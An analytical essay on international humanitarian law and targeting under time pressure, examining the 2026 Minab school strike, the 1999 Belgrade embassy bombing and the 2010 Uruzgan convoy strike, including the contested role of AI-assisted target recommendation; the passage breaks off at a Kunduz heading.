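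Lawyers disagree about whether the change went too far or made much difference. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls it a well-intended mistake that could endanger both groups. Two other critics, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, whom Boothby quotes, argue that the new presumption is stricter than the Protocol's, which applies only once doubt arises, because US soldiers must now start by regarding everything around them as civilian. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* asks whether the presumption is redundant, since the manual already required good faith and reliance on available information. Voss thinks both editions in theory require the same evidence for an attack, though starting from the assumption that a person is protected may change how people weigh that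 evidence.

The presumption matters most when a commander has no information about a building, because the building is then off limits. It gives much less protection when the information is wrong. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the commander has an indication that the building is military, and only a fresh check would expose the error. Outdated data of this kind reportedly contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

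### Does every strike need a lawyer?

Article 82 requires states to have legal advisers available "when necessary" to commanders "at the appropriate level", but it does not require a lawyer to review each strike (quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, 2021). The advisers must also help commanders decide what legal instruction to give their troops. Advisers can do much of this work long before a strike, for example while the staff writes the rules of engagement or trains a strike cell.

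Military doctrine goes further than Article 82. In US joint targeting, a legal adviser assesses each proposed target in detail when the staff validates it. Károly Végh, a legal officer in the Hungarian armed forces, describes the procedure in *A Five-Step Legal Assessment in the Joint Targeting Process* and says the adviser should stay involved throughout the targeting cycle. A headquarters that skips the review may break its own procedures without violating Article 82. The commander must still verify the target and judge whether the harm would be excessive, with or without a lawyer's help.

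Article 82 also does not specify how senior or independent the advisers must be. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) argues that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth undermined legal oversight of combat operations by removing senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct and replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The removals probably do not breach Article 82 if commanders still have advisers, but lawyers who fear losing their jobs may be less willing to question a strike.

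### Does self-defence relax proportionality?

Under the wording of Article 57, self-defence can shorten the procedure but does not relax the proportionality rule. Boothby agrees with the US manual that the need to respond at once when troops are in contact with the enemy can limit which precautions are feasible. But the ban on attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm does not depend on feasibility, and it contains no exception for troops under fire.

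Urgency can still affect how the proportionality rule applies. The rule concerns the harm an attacker expects, and a commander with only seconds to decide will know less about who is inside a building. Saving soldiers' lives probably also counts as a military advantage, so the same risk to a neighbouring family might be excessive when the target is a parked lorry but not when it is a machine gun that is killing a patrol. If the commander can see that the harm would still be excessive, the attack is prohibited even if it would save the patrol.

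### When the attacker chose to hurry

The main dispute is about time pressure that attackers create themselves. On one view, the law requires fewer precautions when there is less time, whatever the reason for the shortage, and judges commanders only on what they could know and do at that moment. The US manual partly supports this view. It lets commanders who have no time for further checks act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they know. Krass said this also applied in high-intensity conflicts.

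The argument for this approach is that people acting in good faith make mistakes in war, and that these mistakes look more obvious afterwards than they did at the time. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reasoned that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily show that they are inadequate. Quéguiner replies that investigators must still examine each incident, and that an attacker whose precautions repeatedly fail must change them.

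Human Rights Watch takes the opposing view in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks held that June. It accepts that feasibility depends on circumstances, including operational constraints. But it argues that if a military chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification, it cannot use that lack of time to excuse skipped precautions. The briefing cites an academic article for this position rather than a treaty provision or a court judgment. The usual definition of "feasible" refers to the circumstances at the time and does not mention who caused them, so the position is an interpretation of the law, not an established rule.

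Still, Article 57 gives it some support. The duty of constant care covers military operations as a whole, including troop movements before any fighting, and Quéguiner argues that this duty can create obligations of its own. The duty to verify falls on everyone who plans or decides on an attack, including the general who sets the pace of a campaign and the officer who approves the last strike of the night. Quéguiner likewise comments that the planners in the NATO convoy case could be liable for failing to ask questions earlier, even though they acted properly once they had doubts.

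Much of the disagreement disappears if each person is responsible for their own decisions, given the time they had to make them. An analyst with 14 minutes per target may have done everything feasible, while the commander who allowed only 14 minutes may not have. The commander should also answer only for what was known at the time, but that would include how many analysts were on duty and how long the target list was.

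How far a good military reason can justify the pace remains in dispute. A fast opening may destroy weapons before the enemy can move or fire them, and the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations. Human Rights Watch offers no test for distinguishing necessary speed from merely convenient speed. The answer probably depends on which of the three causes of haste applies.

The two sides largely agree about cases where the target or threat sets the deadline. The attacker did not choose when the launcher appeared or the missile took off, so a brief check may be all the law can require. But armed forces know such moments will come, and they can feasibly prepare by training crews and setting criteria. Boothby applies this reasoning to systems that respond in fractions of a second. In his provisional view, the duty of good faith extends to the people who buy, test, install, activate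 and monitor these systems, independently of the policy requirements in the US directive on autonomous weapons.

The law is harder to apply when staff are overloaded. If an enemy offensive produces hundreds of targets that threaten friendly troops, the defenders have to divide their analysts among the targets. The law takes into account the resources reasonably available to the defenders and sets no minimum number of analysts. But if the overload comes from the attacker's own list of fixed targets, the commander can shorten the list or let some targets wait. If waiting would do little military harm, postponing the strike is a feasible precaution, and a shortage of analysts is a weak excuse for not taking it.

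The Human Rights Watch argument is most persuasive when a command simply chose a fast tempo. But even when there is a military reason for speed, it may apply to only some of the targets. Suppose the 1,000 targets that get about 14 minutes each include 200 launchers and aircraft that could soon move, and 800 buildings that can wait. If the buildings wait, the same analysts can give each urgent target 72 minutes. The need to hit the urgent targets quickly does not explain why the buildings got only 14 minutes each.

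Over time, a fast tempo may also change what lawyers and commanders regard as reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that if rapid AI-assisted campaigns become normal, people may come to regard fewer precautions as feasible and excuse more civilian deaths as honest mistakes. They argue that commanders should also answer for risks they should have known about, such as known weaknesses in a target database. Under that standard, a commander who had ignored warnings about old data could not defend a strike by saying there were only minutes to approve it.

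## Do planned strikes get the checks their time allows?

Strikes on fixed targets leave the most time for checking, because the targets don't move and staff can prepare for months. If checks were missed mainly for lack of time, these strikes should seldom go wrong because of a missed check. The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 suggests that lack of time is not the main reason.

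The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. US targeting records still listed the school building as military. Unnamed officials have told reporters that the targeting databases carried warnings about old intelligence and that senior commanders bypassed them. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the public account comes mostly from these officials, satellite images and people in Minab.

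### The morning of the strike

US and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 am local time. Amnesty International (2026) interviewed a resident who had been in touch with four people with direct knowledge of the attack. He said that at about 10 am school staff started phoning parents and asking them to collect their children, about 15 minutes before the authorities closed every school in the country. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45 am.

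Just Security places the attack between about 10.00 and 10.45 and describes three strikes on the compound. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to an interior prayer room and called their parents, and the second strike hit that room. The two accounts differ on whether the calls began before or after the first impact. In both, the attack came during the morning session of an ordinary school day.

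The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US Navy ships fire at fixed coordinates. Munitions experts found that photographs of the fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and a video shows one hitting the naval base next door the same day. President Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks too. According to a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, no US official has offered evidence for that. Satellite images taken afterwards showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, which looks like a planned attack on several aim points in a compound rather than a single stray missile.

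Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of 168 children and 14 adults. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students were killed, according to Reuters (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165 civilians, and other outlets give about 120 children. Some figures include only children, but this does not fully explain the differences, since the UN mission's total is lower than Iranian state media's figure for children alone.

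### How a school remained a military target

The school building was once part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two on one site, but by 2016 a fence divides them and the school has its own entrance. 袁 (2026) gives these dates in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The New York Times (2026) found more signs of the change in the images. The watchtowers near the building were gone, and it had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. According to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. An image from December 2025 appears to show people playing in the yard.

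The school still had ties to the Guard. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to an Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and it lay within the same outer wall as the base. These facts help explain how an analyst could glance at the compound and see a single military site, but neither makes a school a lawful target.

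At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool wasn't linked to the official database from which the US military develops its targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Bloomberg reported this in June 2026, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* retells it from the Los Angeles Times. Staff looked at the building several times over the years, but none of them updated its entry.

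The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both MIDB and MARS, did not directly address these flaws when Bloomberg asked about them.

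When the DIA passed the target to Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, the coding still labelled the school as military, according to people briefed on the investigators' preliminary findings. In March, the investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command.

Reports differ on how old the intelligence was. CNN's sources described information about ten years old, while The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. Images from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the entrances and the play area. If analysts relied on those, the age of the images was only part of the problem, because someone also needed to compare them with earlier ones and ask what the changes meant.

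Two more checks were available before the strike. Drawing on interviews with former officials, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether reviewers asked for this comparison in Minab. Without it, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

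The other check is target vetting, in which analysts test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. US doctrine makes it optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

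An internet search might have been enough to identify the school, which had a website and had been visible online for years. Albergotti notes that the school also turned up in a scan of Iranian business listings.

### The warnings and the rush for targets

On 7 July 2026, CNN cited three unnamed sources who said that MIDB and MARS had both indicated that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets, and they appeared repeatedly. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that two of the sources gave the reason as "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.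 They also said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The sources said that Pentagon leaders pushed junior officers to produce targets quickly in the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. The staff responded by updating the "high-level" targets first. These were missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed to pose the greatest and most direct threat to US forces. When the attack began, many of the "low-level" entries, including the school's, were still out of date.

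Updating the launchers' records first was reasonable, because a launcher's recorded position may be wrong within hours and a launcher that survives can kill people the same day. The command then went wrong by striking buildings whose records it had not yet updated, as though those records were current.

Strikes came much faster at the start of the war than later. RUSI's figure for the first 12 hours is nearly 900 strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, an average of about 170 every 12 hours. The opening pace was about five times that average, though the comparison is rough because one target may take several strikes.

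Staff cuts may have made matters worse. A former Pentagon employee told TribLive that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that updates stopped after the office responsible for them shrank sharply under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Tim Hawkins, Central Command's spokesman, denied reports that the command had only one person doing this work, but would not say how many it had.

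The cuts cannot be the whole explanation. The school had been separate from the base since 2016, the analyst wrote the note in 2019, and Hegseth took office in 2025. For most of a decade, larger staffs left the entry unchanged. The cuts probably removed a last chance to correct it. A current no-strike list that included the school could have prevented the attack.

Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre on precision warfare, says in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that nobody rechecked whether the site was still military or whether civilians were there. He was not part of the operation, but his criticism matches what CNN's sources describe.

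### What part did AI play?

Early suspicion fell on AI. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI system that combines intelligence feeds and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude was embedded in it, and according to The Decoder it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Albergotti's sources rejected the suspicion in March. They said the compound was a deliberate target, probably from a list the US had compiled over decades, and that people had missed the changes at the site. In their account, the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not to pick out fixed ones already on file.

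Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command but was not involved in the operation, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The inquiry has not been published, so the role of AI remains unresolved.

Both accounts can be true. A program that ranks targets from an existing list can recommend a building that people wrongly added to it years ago. If Maven worked from the DIA's coding, its recommendation repeated the DIA's mistake and was not independent evidence that the building was military. A busy officer may wrongly treat it as independent confirmation.

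Albergotti thinks a deeper look at the imagery or a simple web search could have caught the error, and that AI software can take in far more information than human analysts. But Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are old for this field, and recognising a vehicle in a photograph is a different task from noticing that a building now has a playground. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. That check would have been useful in Minab. But the databases also produced automatic warnings, which commanders passed over.

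### What the government has confirmed

The US government has publicly confirmed little about the strike. It opened a formal investigation in March. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), the military has not officially acknowledged responsibility, but Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Trump has said "it is possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces led to the strike. He has also said he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

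Nearly everything else comes from people who spoke anonymously, including the preliminary finding of US responsibility, the bypassed warnings and the pressure for targets. The claims about old data are the best supported, because several news organisations obtained them from their own sources and anyone can check the satellite images. The claim about commanders is weaker, because it comes from three people who spoke to one broadcaster, and none of the reports names the commander who decided or reproduces a warning.

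Central Command has had the findings of the inquiry into the Iran school strike for months. Cohen reports that a general from outside the command led the inquiry and submitted a first version in April. One US official said the delay was due to failures that went back years and several layers of possible missteps that needed further examination. In July, about two dozen Democratic senators wrote that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported on the demands from Congress that month in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

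In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the release of the Minab school report before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report had been nearly finished for months. The elections have passed, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has published it.

By early July, the military had also not ordered a check that normally follows a strike, the third and final stage of the battle damage assessment. In this stage, DIA analysts usually go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Analysts had completed the first two stages within a week. Those stages cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen's sources call the lack of a third stage unprecedented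 for such a prominent strike, while a US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

The sources also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. If so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not use those lessons to find other outdated entries.

The same sources linked the omission to an earlier dispute. In 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The assessment angered the White House and Hegseth, and the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The link is the sources' interpretation, but analysts who saw this may well have become less willing to press unwelcome doubts.

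### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

A planned strike went wrong in a similar way on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, when a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with precision-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July.

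The CIA itself had proposed the target. Its officers knew the target's street address but not which building it was, so they estimated the position from the numbering of other streets. Tenet called this method severely flawed. It came from land navigation and could give only an approximate location, which was too imprecise for aiming a bomb.

The later reviews should have caught the mistake, but they found nothing wrong because the embassy had moved in 1996 and none of the databases the reviewers consulted had its correct location. Nobody asked people who might have known the building, although diplomats visited it regularly. Tenet also said that the databases had been poorly maintained because the staff had too much work.

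One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the procurement headquarters, but did not know that it was an embassy. The officer raised the matter informally with colleagues and with military staff working on the campaign. The doubt did not reach the senior people who could have taken the target off the list, and the bombing went ahead.

The databases failed in almost the same way in both cases. The official record still showed a building's old use, and each later review relied on that record. The warning in Belgrade was one person's doubt about one target, whereas in Minab, if CNN's sources are right, automatic alerts covered a large number of targets without indicating what was wrong with any of them.

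The CIA's senior managers apparently never heard the officer's doubt, whereas Central Command's senior commanders reportedly knew about the warnings and went ahead. Better communication might therefore have saved the embassy, but it is not clear that it would have saved the school.

Time pressure also explains less about the Belgrade strike. The air campaign was more than six weeks old, and the procurement agency was not about to move its headquarters. Waiting a day or two to settle the officer's question would have done little harm. Evidently, a strike can go ahead despite a doubt, even without a rush on the scale of Iran, if nobody is required to settle the doubt first.

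### Why the warnings gave way

In both cases the strike would go ahead unless someone stopped it. The officer in 1999 had no power to hold the target back while colleagues looked into the question. In 2026, staff received alerts to update the data, but commanders could evidently approve the strikes without the updates. No one had to produce new evidence or sign off on the risk in response to the officer's question or the alerts.

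Staff can ignore a warning about an old target entry with no immediate consequences for themselves, while heeding it takes analysts' time and may delay a target that a superior has asked for. When superiors judge staff by how many targets they deliver, they will usually ignore the warning. This can happen even when everyone involved cares about civilians, because a commander may sincerely expect most of the old entries to be correct, and may be right.

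The expectation that an out-of-date entry is still correct becomes dangerous when it covers a long list. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows the real numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that 500 entries are out of date and each has a 1 per cent chance of now being a civilian building. The commander is 99 per cent likely to be right about any single entry. But the list should contain about five mistakes, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. A commander who strikes the whole list could therefore dismiss each warning for a plausible reason and still be almost certain to hit something civilian.

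The existing US rule also does not bar the use of imagery more than 90 days old. The commander must hear about the added risk but may then proceed. In the Minab case, an image from December 2025 was less than 90 days old on the day of the strike, but it is not clear whether anyone on the targeting staff had looked at it.

Databases could treat an outdated entry more strictly in several ways.

| Rule for an outdated entry | What happens if staff run out of time | Main weakness |
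|---|---|---|
| Display a warning | The strike goes ahead | Nobody has to respond |
| Require a named commander to accept the risk | The strike goes ahead only if someone signs | One signature may cover hundreds of targets |
| Require new evidence, such as a recent image that an analyst has compared with older ones | The target waits | Urgent targets wait too |
| Require new evidence, but let a named commander exempt an urgent target | Buildings wait; launchers can go ahead | Staff may call too many targets urgent |

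The last rule seems best because it allows speed where speed matters and identifies who asked for it. It would need a narrow definition of "urgent", because the U.S. Air Force has complained that people already label targets "time-sensitive" when they are unlikely to move. The exemption should also apply to one target at a time, since having to sign a separate form for each of 500 buildings may lead a commander to reconsider whether all of them need to be hit on the first day.

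None of these rules guarantees a correct answer. Staff had looked at the building in Minab several times without updating its entry, and another quick look at the same pictures might not have led them to update it either. A rule that requires new evidence is useful only if it specifies what counts. Staff could meet it by comparing images from different years or searching public maps, but not by just putting a new date on an old conclusion.

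### Would checking every target have cost too much?

A defender of the commanders could reply that a war plan cannot wait for perfect data. If Central Command had taken the time to re-examine every entry, it might have lost the advantage of surprise, or left launchers able to fire at US bases and at cities in the region, and people might have died because of the delay.

The objection about launchers is serious, but it applies only to launchers, and Central Command had updated those entries first. Holding back strikes on buildings with outdated entries would not have delayed any strike on a launcher, provided the two lists were separate, and it might have freed missiles and aircraft for more urgent targets. The objection would be stronger if the analysts needed to check the buildings also had to keep tracking launchers through the first days of the war, because strikes on the buildings might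 then have been delayed for a long time.

Analysts can compare satellite images and search the internet without alerting anyone in Iran, so the checks would threaten surprise only if they forced the government to postpone the whole attack. A longer wait gives more chances for a leak and more time for the enemy to disperse. Whether the checks would have forced a delay depends on how much work there was. A team of 20 could give a thousand entries the five-minute recheck described earlier in about half a working day. A proper comparison of images might take an hour per entry, or 50 hours for each team member, which is just over six eight-hour shifts. That is a real burden for a staff already under pressure, but it is a short time compared with the years the entry was wrong.

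The reply is stronger for the base than for the school. A naval base near the Strait of Hormuz may hold boats, weapons and crews that will leave once the war begins, so a strike in the first hour can hit targets that a strike a week later would miss. For some targets at a fixed site, then, q in the earlier formula, the chance that delay lets a genuine target escape, is not close to zero.

Even so, the attackers could probably have left out the one building they had not confirmed and struck the rest, because the explosions were spread over some 325 metres. If they had known about the school, they could also have attacked the buildings nearest to it at night, when the pupils were at home. Sparing the school itself would have lost them no military advantage, because by every published account it had no military use. The commanders did not know that, but instructions in the databases called for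 an update, whose purpose was to find out.

Hegseth alleged at a briefing in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. If US commanders had had evidence that this school was being used that way, the argument for urgency would have been much stronger. But the officials who have spoken about the case describe a mistake based on old data.

After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and added checks on its intelligence, so it evidently came to think that more verification was feasible. That does not settle what was feasible on the first day, when surprise still mattered and the target list was longest. The unpublished investigation could help settle this by giving the number of outdated entries, the number of analysts on duty and the date commanders first saw the warnings. If the warnings appeared the night before the attack, the commanders had a hard choice. If they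 had been available for weeks, the case for going ahead is much weaker, because the staff could have checked most of the buildings while preparations for war continued.

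## Which checks survive when a strike is decided within hours or minutes?

A strike cell, the team that handles dynamic strikes, may have an afternoon or only ten minutes to deal with a target, but it still performs most of the checks used for planned strikes in some form. Three strikes that killed civilians, in Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul, suggest that people often had time for another check. In Uruzgan and Kunduz, somebody raised a doubt or had the right information, but it did not reach the person controlling the weapon in time.

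### What a strike cell keeps, shortens and drops

| Check | What usually happens to it |
|---|---|
| Positive identification | Kept, using whatever evidence is at hand |
| No-strike list | Kept, if someone has the list and compares it with the aim point |
| Legal advice | Kept, if the lawyer is already on the operations floor |
| Collateral damage estimate | Shortened |
| Choice of weapon | Narrowed to what is within reach |
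| Approval | Moved to a lower level |
| Long observation of civilian life | Dropped, unless someone did it earlier |

The quality of each check depends on what the strike cell already has. Huntley points out that staff planning a strike can keep watching an unclear target and ask for more intelligence, while a strike cell has to use the sensors and weapons immediately available. If nobody has already studied how civilians move around the area, the shortened damage estimate will leave that out. A lawyer on the operations floor can still ask the usual questions about the source and age of the intelligence.

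Haste also affects the attack itself. The U.S. Air Force warns that staff may give less thought to fuze settings and the direction of attack, or divert an aircraft whose weapons don't suit the target. Either can endanger civilians and friendly troops. The aircrew may also be at greater risk because they may fly without the jamming and other support a planned mission would have.

The U.S. Air Force recommends saving time by delegating approval to the command post that has the best information and can talk directly to the crew. This works badly if the information is spread over several places, as it was in Uruzgan.

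### Why self-defence strikes face fewer restrictions

The rules require less of a self-defence strike because soldiers may die while someone completes an estimate or seeks a general's approval. This reasoning is harder to apply to an attack that has not begun than to one already under way. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, which Huntley quotes, requires a reasonable belief, based on everything known at the time, that an attack is imminent. Huntley adds that some action must demonstrate the intent to attack.

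Several reviews found that strikes in defence of partner forces were especially dangerous to civilians, above all in Syria, where partners often had no US troops with them to check their reports.

Lighter rules also give people a reason to claim self-defence. The New York Times reported an accusation that US special operations personnel in strike cells had deliberately misdescribed the grounds for strikes to avoid the normal process. Huntley calls the accusation troubling but argues that a large number of self-defence strikes is not suspicious in itself. The Islamic State had no established bases or clearly marked fighters and attacked from civilian places, so staff could seldom plan strikes far ahead. US special forces also worked alongside partner troops, which put more Americans in danger and led to more strikes to protect them.

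Huntley's explanation shows how the number could be high without any dishonesty, but it does not show that the reason given for any particular strike was honest. Checking that would require comparing the reason with the strike's video and radio records.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops flew by helicopter to the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. They took off at 2.45 am, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). A Predator drone followed vehicles travelling some kilometres away. Its crew spoke by radio from Nevada to an air controller who was with the ground force commander at Khod. Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and typed messages to the drone crew.

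Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the next few hours from the military's investigation file.

| Time (am) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.34 | A gunship protecting the troops leaves because it is low on fuel |
| 5.36–5.38 | The screeners report one child, then two; the pilot tells the controller there are "two possible children" |
| By 5.45 | The ground force commander has asked for more aircraft as a precaution |
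| 6.30 | Two armed helicopters take off, their crews believing that the troops are already in a fight |
| About 6.50 | Two fighter jets fly over, and the vehicles turn west |
| 7.10 | The screeners write that the vehicles seem to be leaving the area |
| About 7.30 | The vehicles are standing still for repairs |
| Soon after 8.00 | A military lawyer reaches the special forces operations centre in Kandahar |
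| 8.20 | A colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, phones Kandahar to press for a strike |
| 8.20–8.30 | The ground force commander, by his own account, reports that he will clear the helicopters to attack |

The helicopters then fired missiles and rockets into the convoy (CTV News, *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*). The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

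By then the drone had been watching for more than three hours. Whether the commander could have waited longer depends on how soon the vehicles could have reached Khod, and the people involved gave investigators very different estimates. The commander estimated 15 to 20 minutes, an officer in Kandahar who arranged air support said 35 to 45 minutes, one helicopter pilot said about three hours, and the lieutenant leading the helicopters said at least a couple of hours.

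A sergeant in Kandahar measured the straight-line distance as 12.8 kilometres. The vehicles had rarely exceeded ten miles an hour (16 kilometres an hour) on the dirt roads, and at that speed the trip would have taken at least 48 minutes. To arrive in 15 minutes, they would have had to average 51 kilometres an hour. They had sped up shortly after seven, which made their travel time uncertain, but they were also heading away from Khod. An investigator put them about 5.5 kilometres from Khod at the start and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck.

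#### The doubts that did not get through

The drone crew resisted the reports of children. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to identify children but not rifles. He told the controller about "possible" children, although the word "possible" did not appear in the messages that an intelligence sergeant later read to investigators. When the controller asked how old the children were, the crew answered "early teens" before consulting the screeners. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

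At 7.10 the screeners wrote that the vehicles appeared to be evading the area, then added that the vehicles were too far from the troops to be outflanking them. The pilot never passed this assessment to the controller. He later told investigators that treating the movement as a possible flanking attack had been "the most conservative call", because it protected the troops. A former brigade commander on the investigating team had understood "conservative" to mean holding fire.

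The screeners were not always right either. At about 7.30 they counted 21 men, two possible children and no women, but a woman who survived recalled that men and women had got out of the cars to pray. The video was poor and showed only a narrow view. An independent reviewer working from the same video could question the crew's interpretation but could not see everyone in the vehicles.

Watching for longer made the crew more confident but no more accurate, because they fitted what they saw to what they already believed. When the passengers prayed, the crew took it as a sign that the passengers were Taliban. When no rifles appeared, the crew supposed that the men had left them in the vehicles.

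#### The lawyer and the other options

Nobody called the lawyer during the night. The special forces at Khod had used an unofficial term, "AirTIC", to request aircraft in case of an attack. "TIC" stands for "troops in contact", the call for aircraft to help soldiers under fire. As the request passed between headquarters, it became an ordinary TIC, and the helicopter crews thought they were responding to an emergency. The staff in Kandahar knew it was a precaution, so they did not start the emergency drill that would normally have brought in the lawyer.

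The officer who took over the day shift saw on the map that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and fetched the lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan asked for the distance, watched the video and advised the commander in Kandahar against an airstrike. He saw no hostile act or intent, thought that children were probably present, and did not consider a few rifles significant in a country where so many people carried them. His later testimony was less clear, because he also told investigators that the vehicles met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times".

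The officers in Kandahar discussed three alternatives:

- Cowan suggested a show of force, meaning a display of military power short of an attack.
- The officer who arranged air support wanted to keep following the vehicles with the drone.
- Another task force offered to send Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles so that soldiers could search them and question the passengers.

The officers chose to stop and search the vehicles. The ground force commander did not know this and had meanwhile decided to attack. To reach him, the officers probably had to type a message to the drone crew in Nevada, who would radio the controller, who would tell the commander to switch on his satellite phone. The commander insists that he sent word of his decision to Kandahar. The day officer says the officers there would have stopped the strike if he had. Investigators could not settle this because the surviving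 transcripts of the commander's pre-strike reports end at 6.50.

The legal check was completed in time, but its result reached the wrong headquarters. The choice of legal justification helped make this possible. The ground force commander would have needed higher approval to kill a Taliban leader on the US target list, but he could respond to an imminent threat on his own authority. His controller told investigators that the commander thought such a leader was in the convoy, but the commander said he had ruled that out. He may sincerely have seen a threat, but the rule gave a commander with both reasons to strike an incentive to cite the one that didn't require higher approval.

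#### Reasons for attacking

The commander had some reason to fear an attack. He was receiving intercepted radio messages about fighters gathering, and reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign that an attack was coming. He could hear an Afghan checkpoint to the south exchanging fire with insurgents. The gunship had left, and bad weather threatened to keep the transport helicopters away that night. He had also waited for hours, and had planned to let the vehicles come much closer before attacking.

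The pressure from Bagram was harder to justify. The colonel there, Gus Benton, arrived in the operations centre and asked "Have we dropped?" before anyone had briefed him. He believed the vehicles were approaching Khod and later admitted he had not consulted a map. An icon on the drone video would have shown him that they were heading south-west, away from the village. When the commander in Kandahar learned how far away the vehicles were, he relaxed and felt he had time to decide.

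Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed inaccurate reports from the drone crew and flawed analysis by commanders. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes his finding that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. McHale also criticised the AirTIC practice and the inexperienced night shift in Kandahar, where senior officers slept through the most dangerous hours. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* says the report also raised questions about the oversight of special operations teams.

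Like AirTIC, the label "troops in contact" could make a distant target sound urgent. In 2009, near Kunduz, a NATO commander declared troops in contact to request air support against hijacked tankers. According to Geographical Imaginations, the tankers were eight to ten kilometres from his position, and he had no troops in the immediate area.

### Kunduz, October 2015

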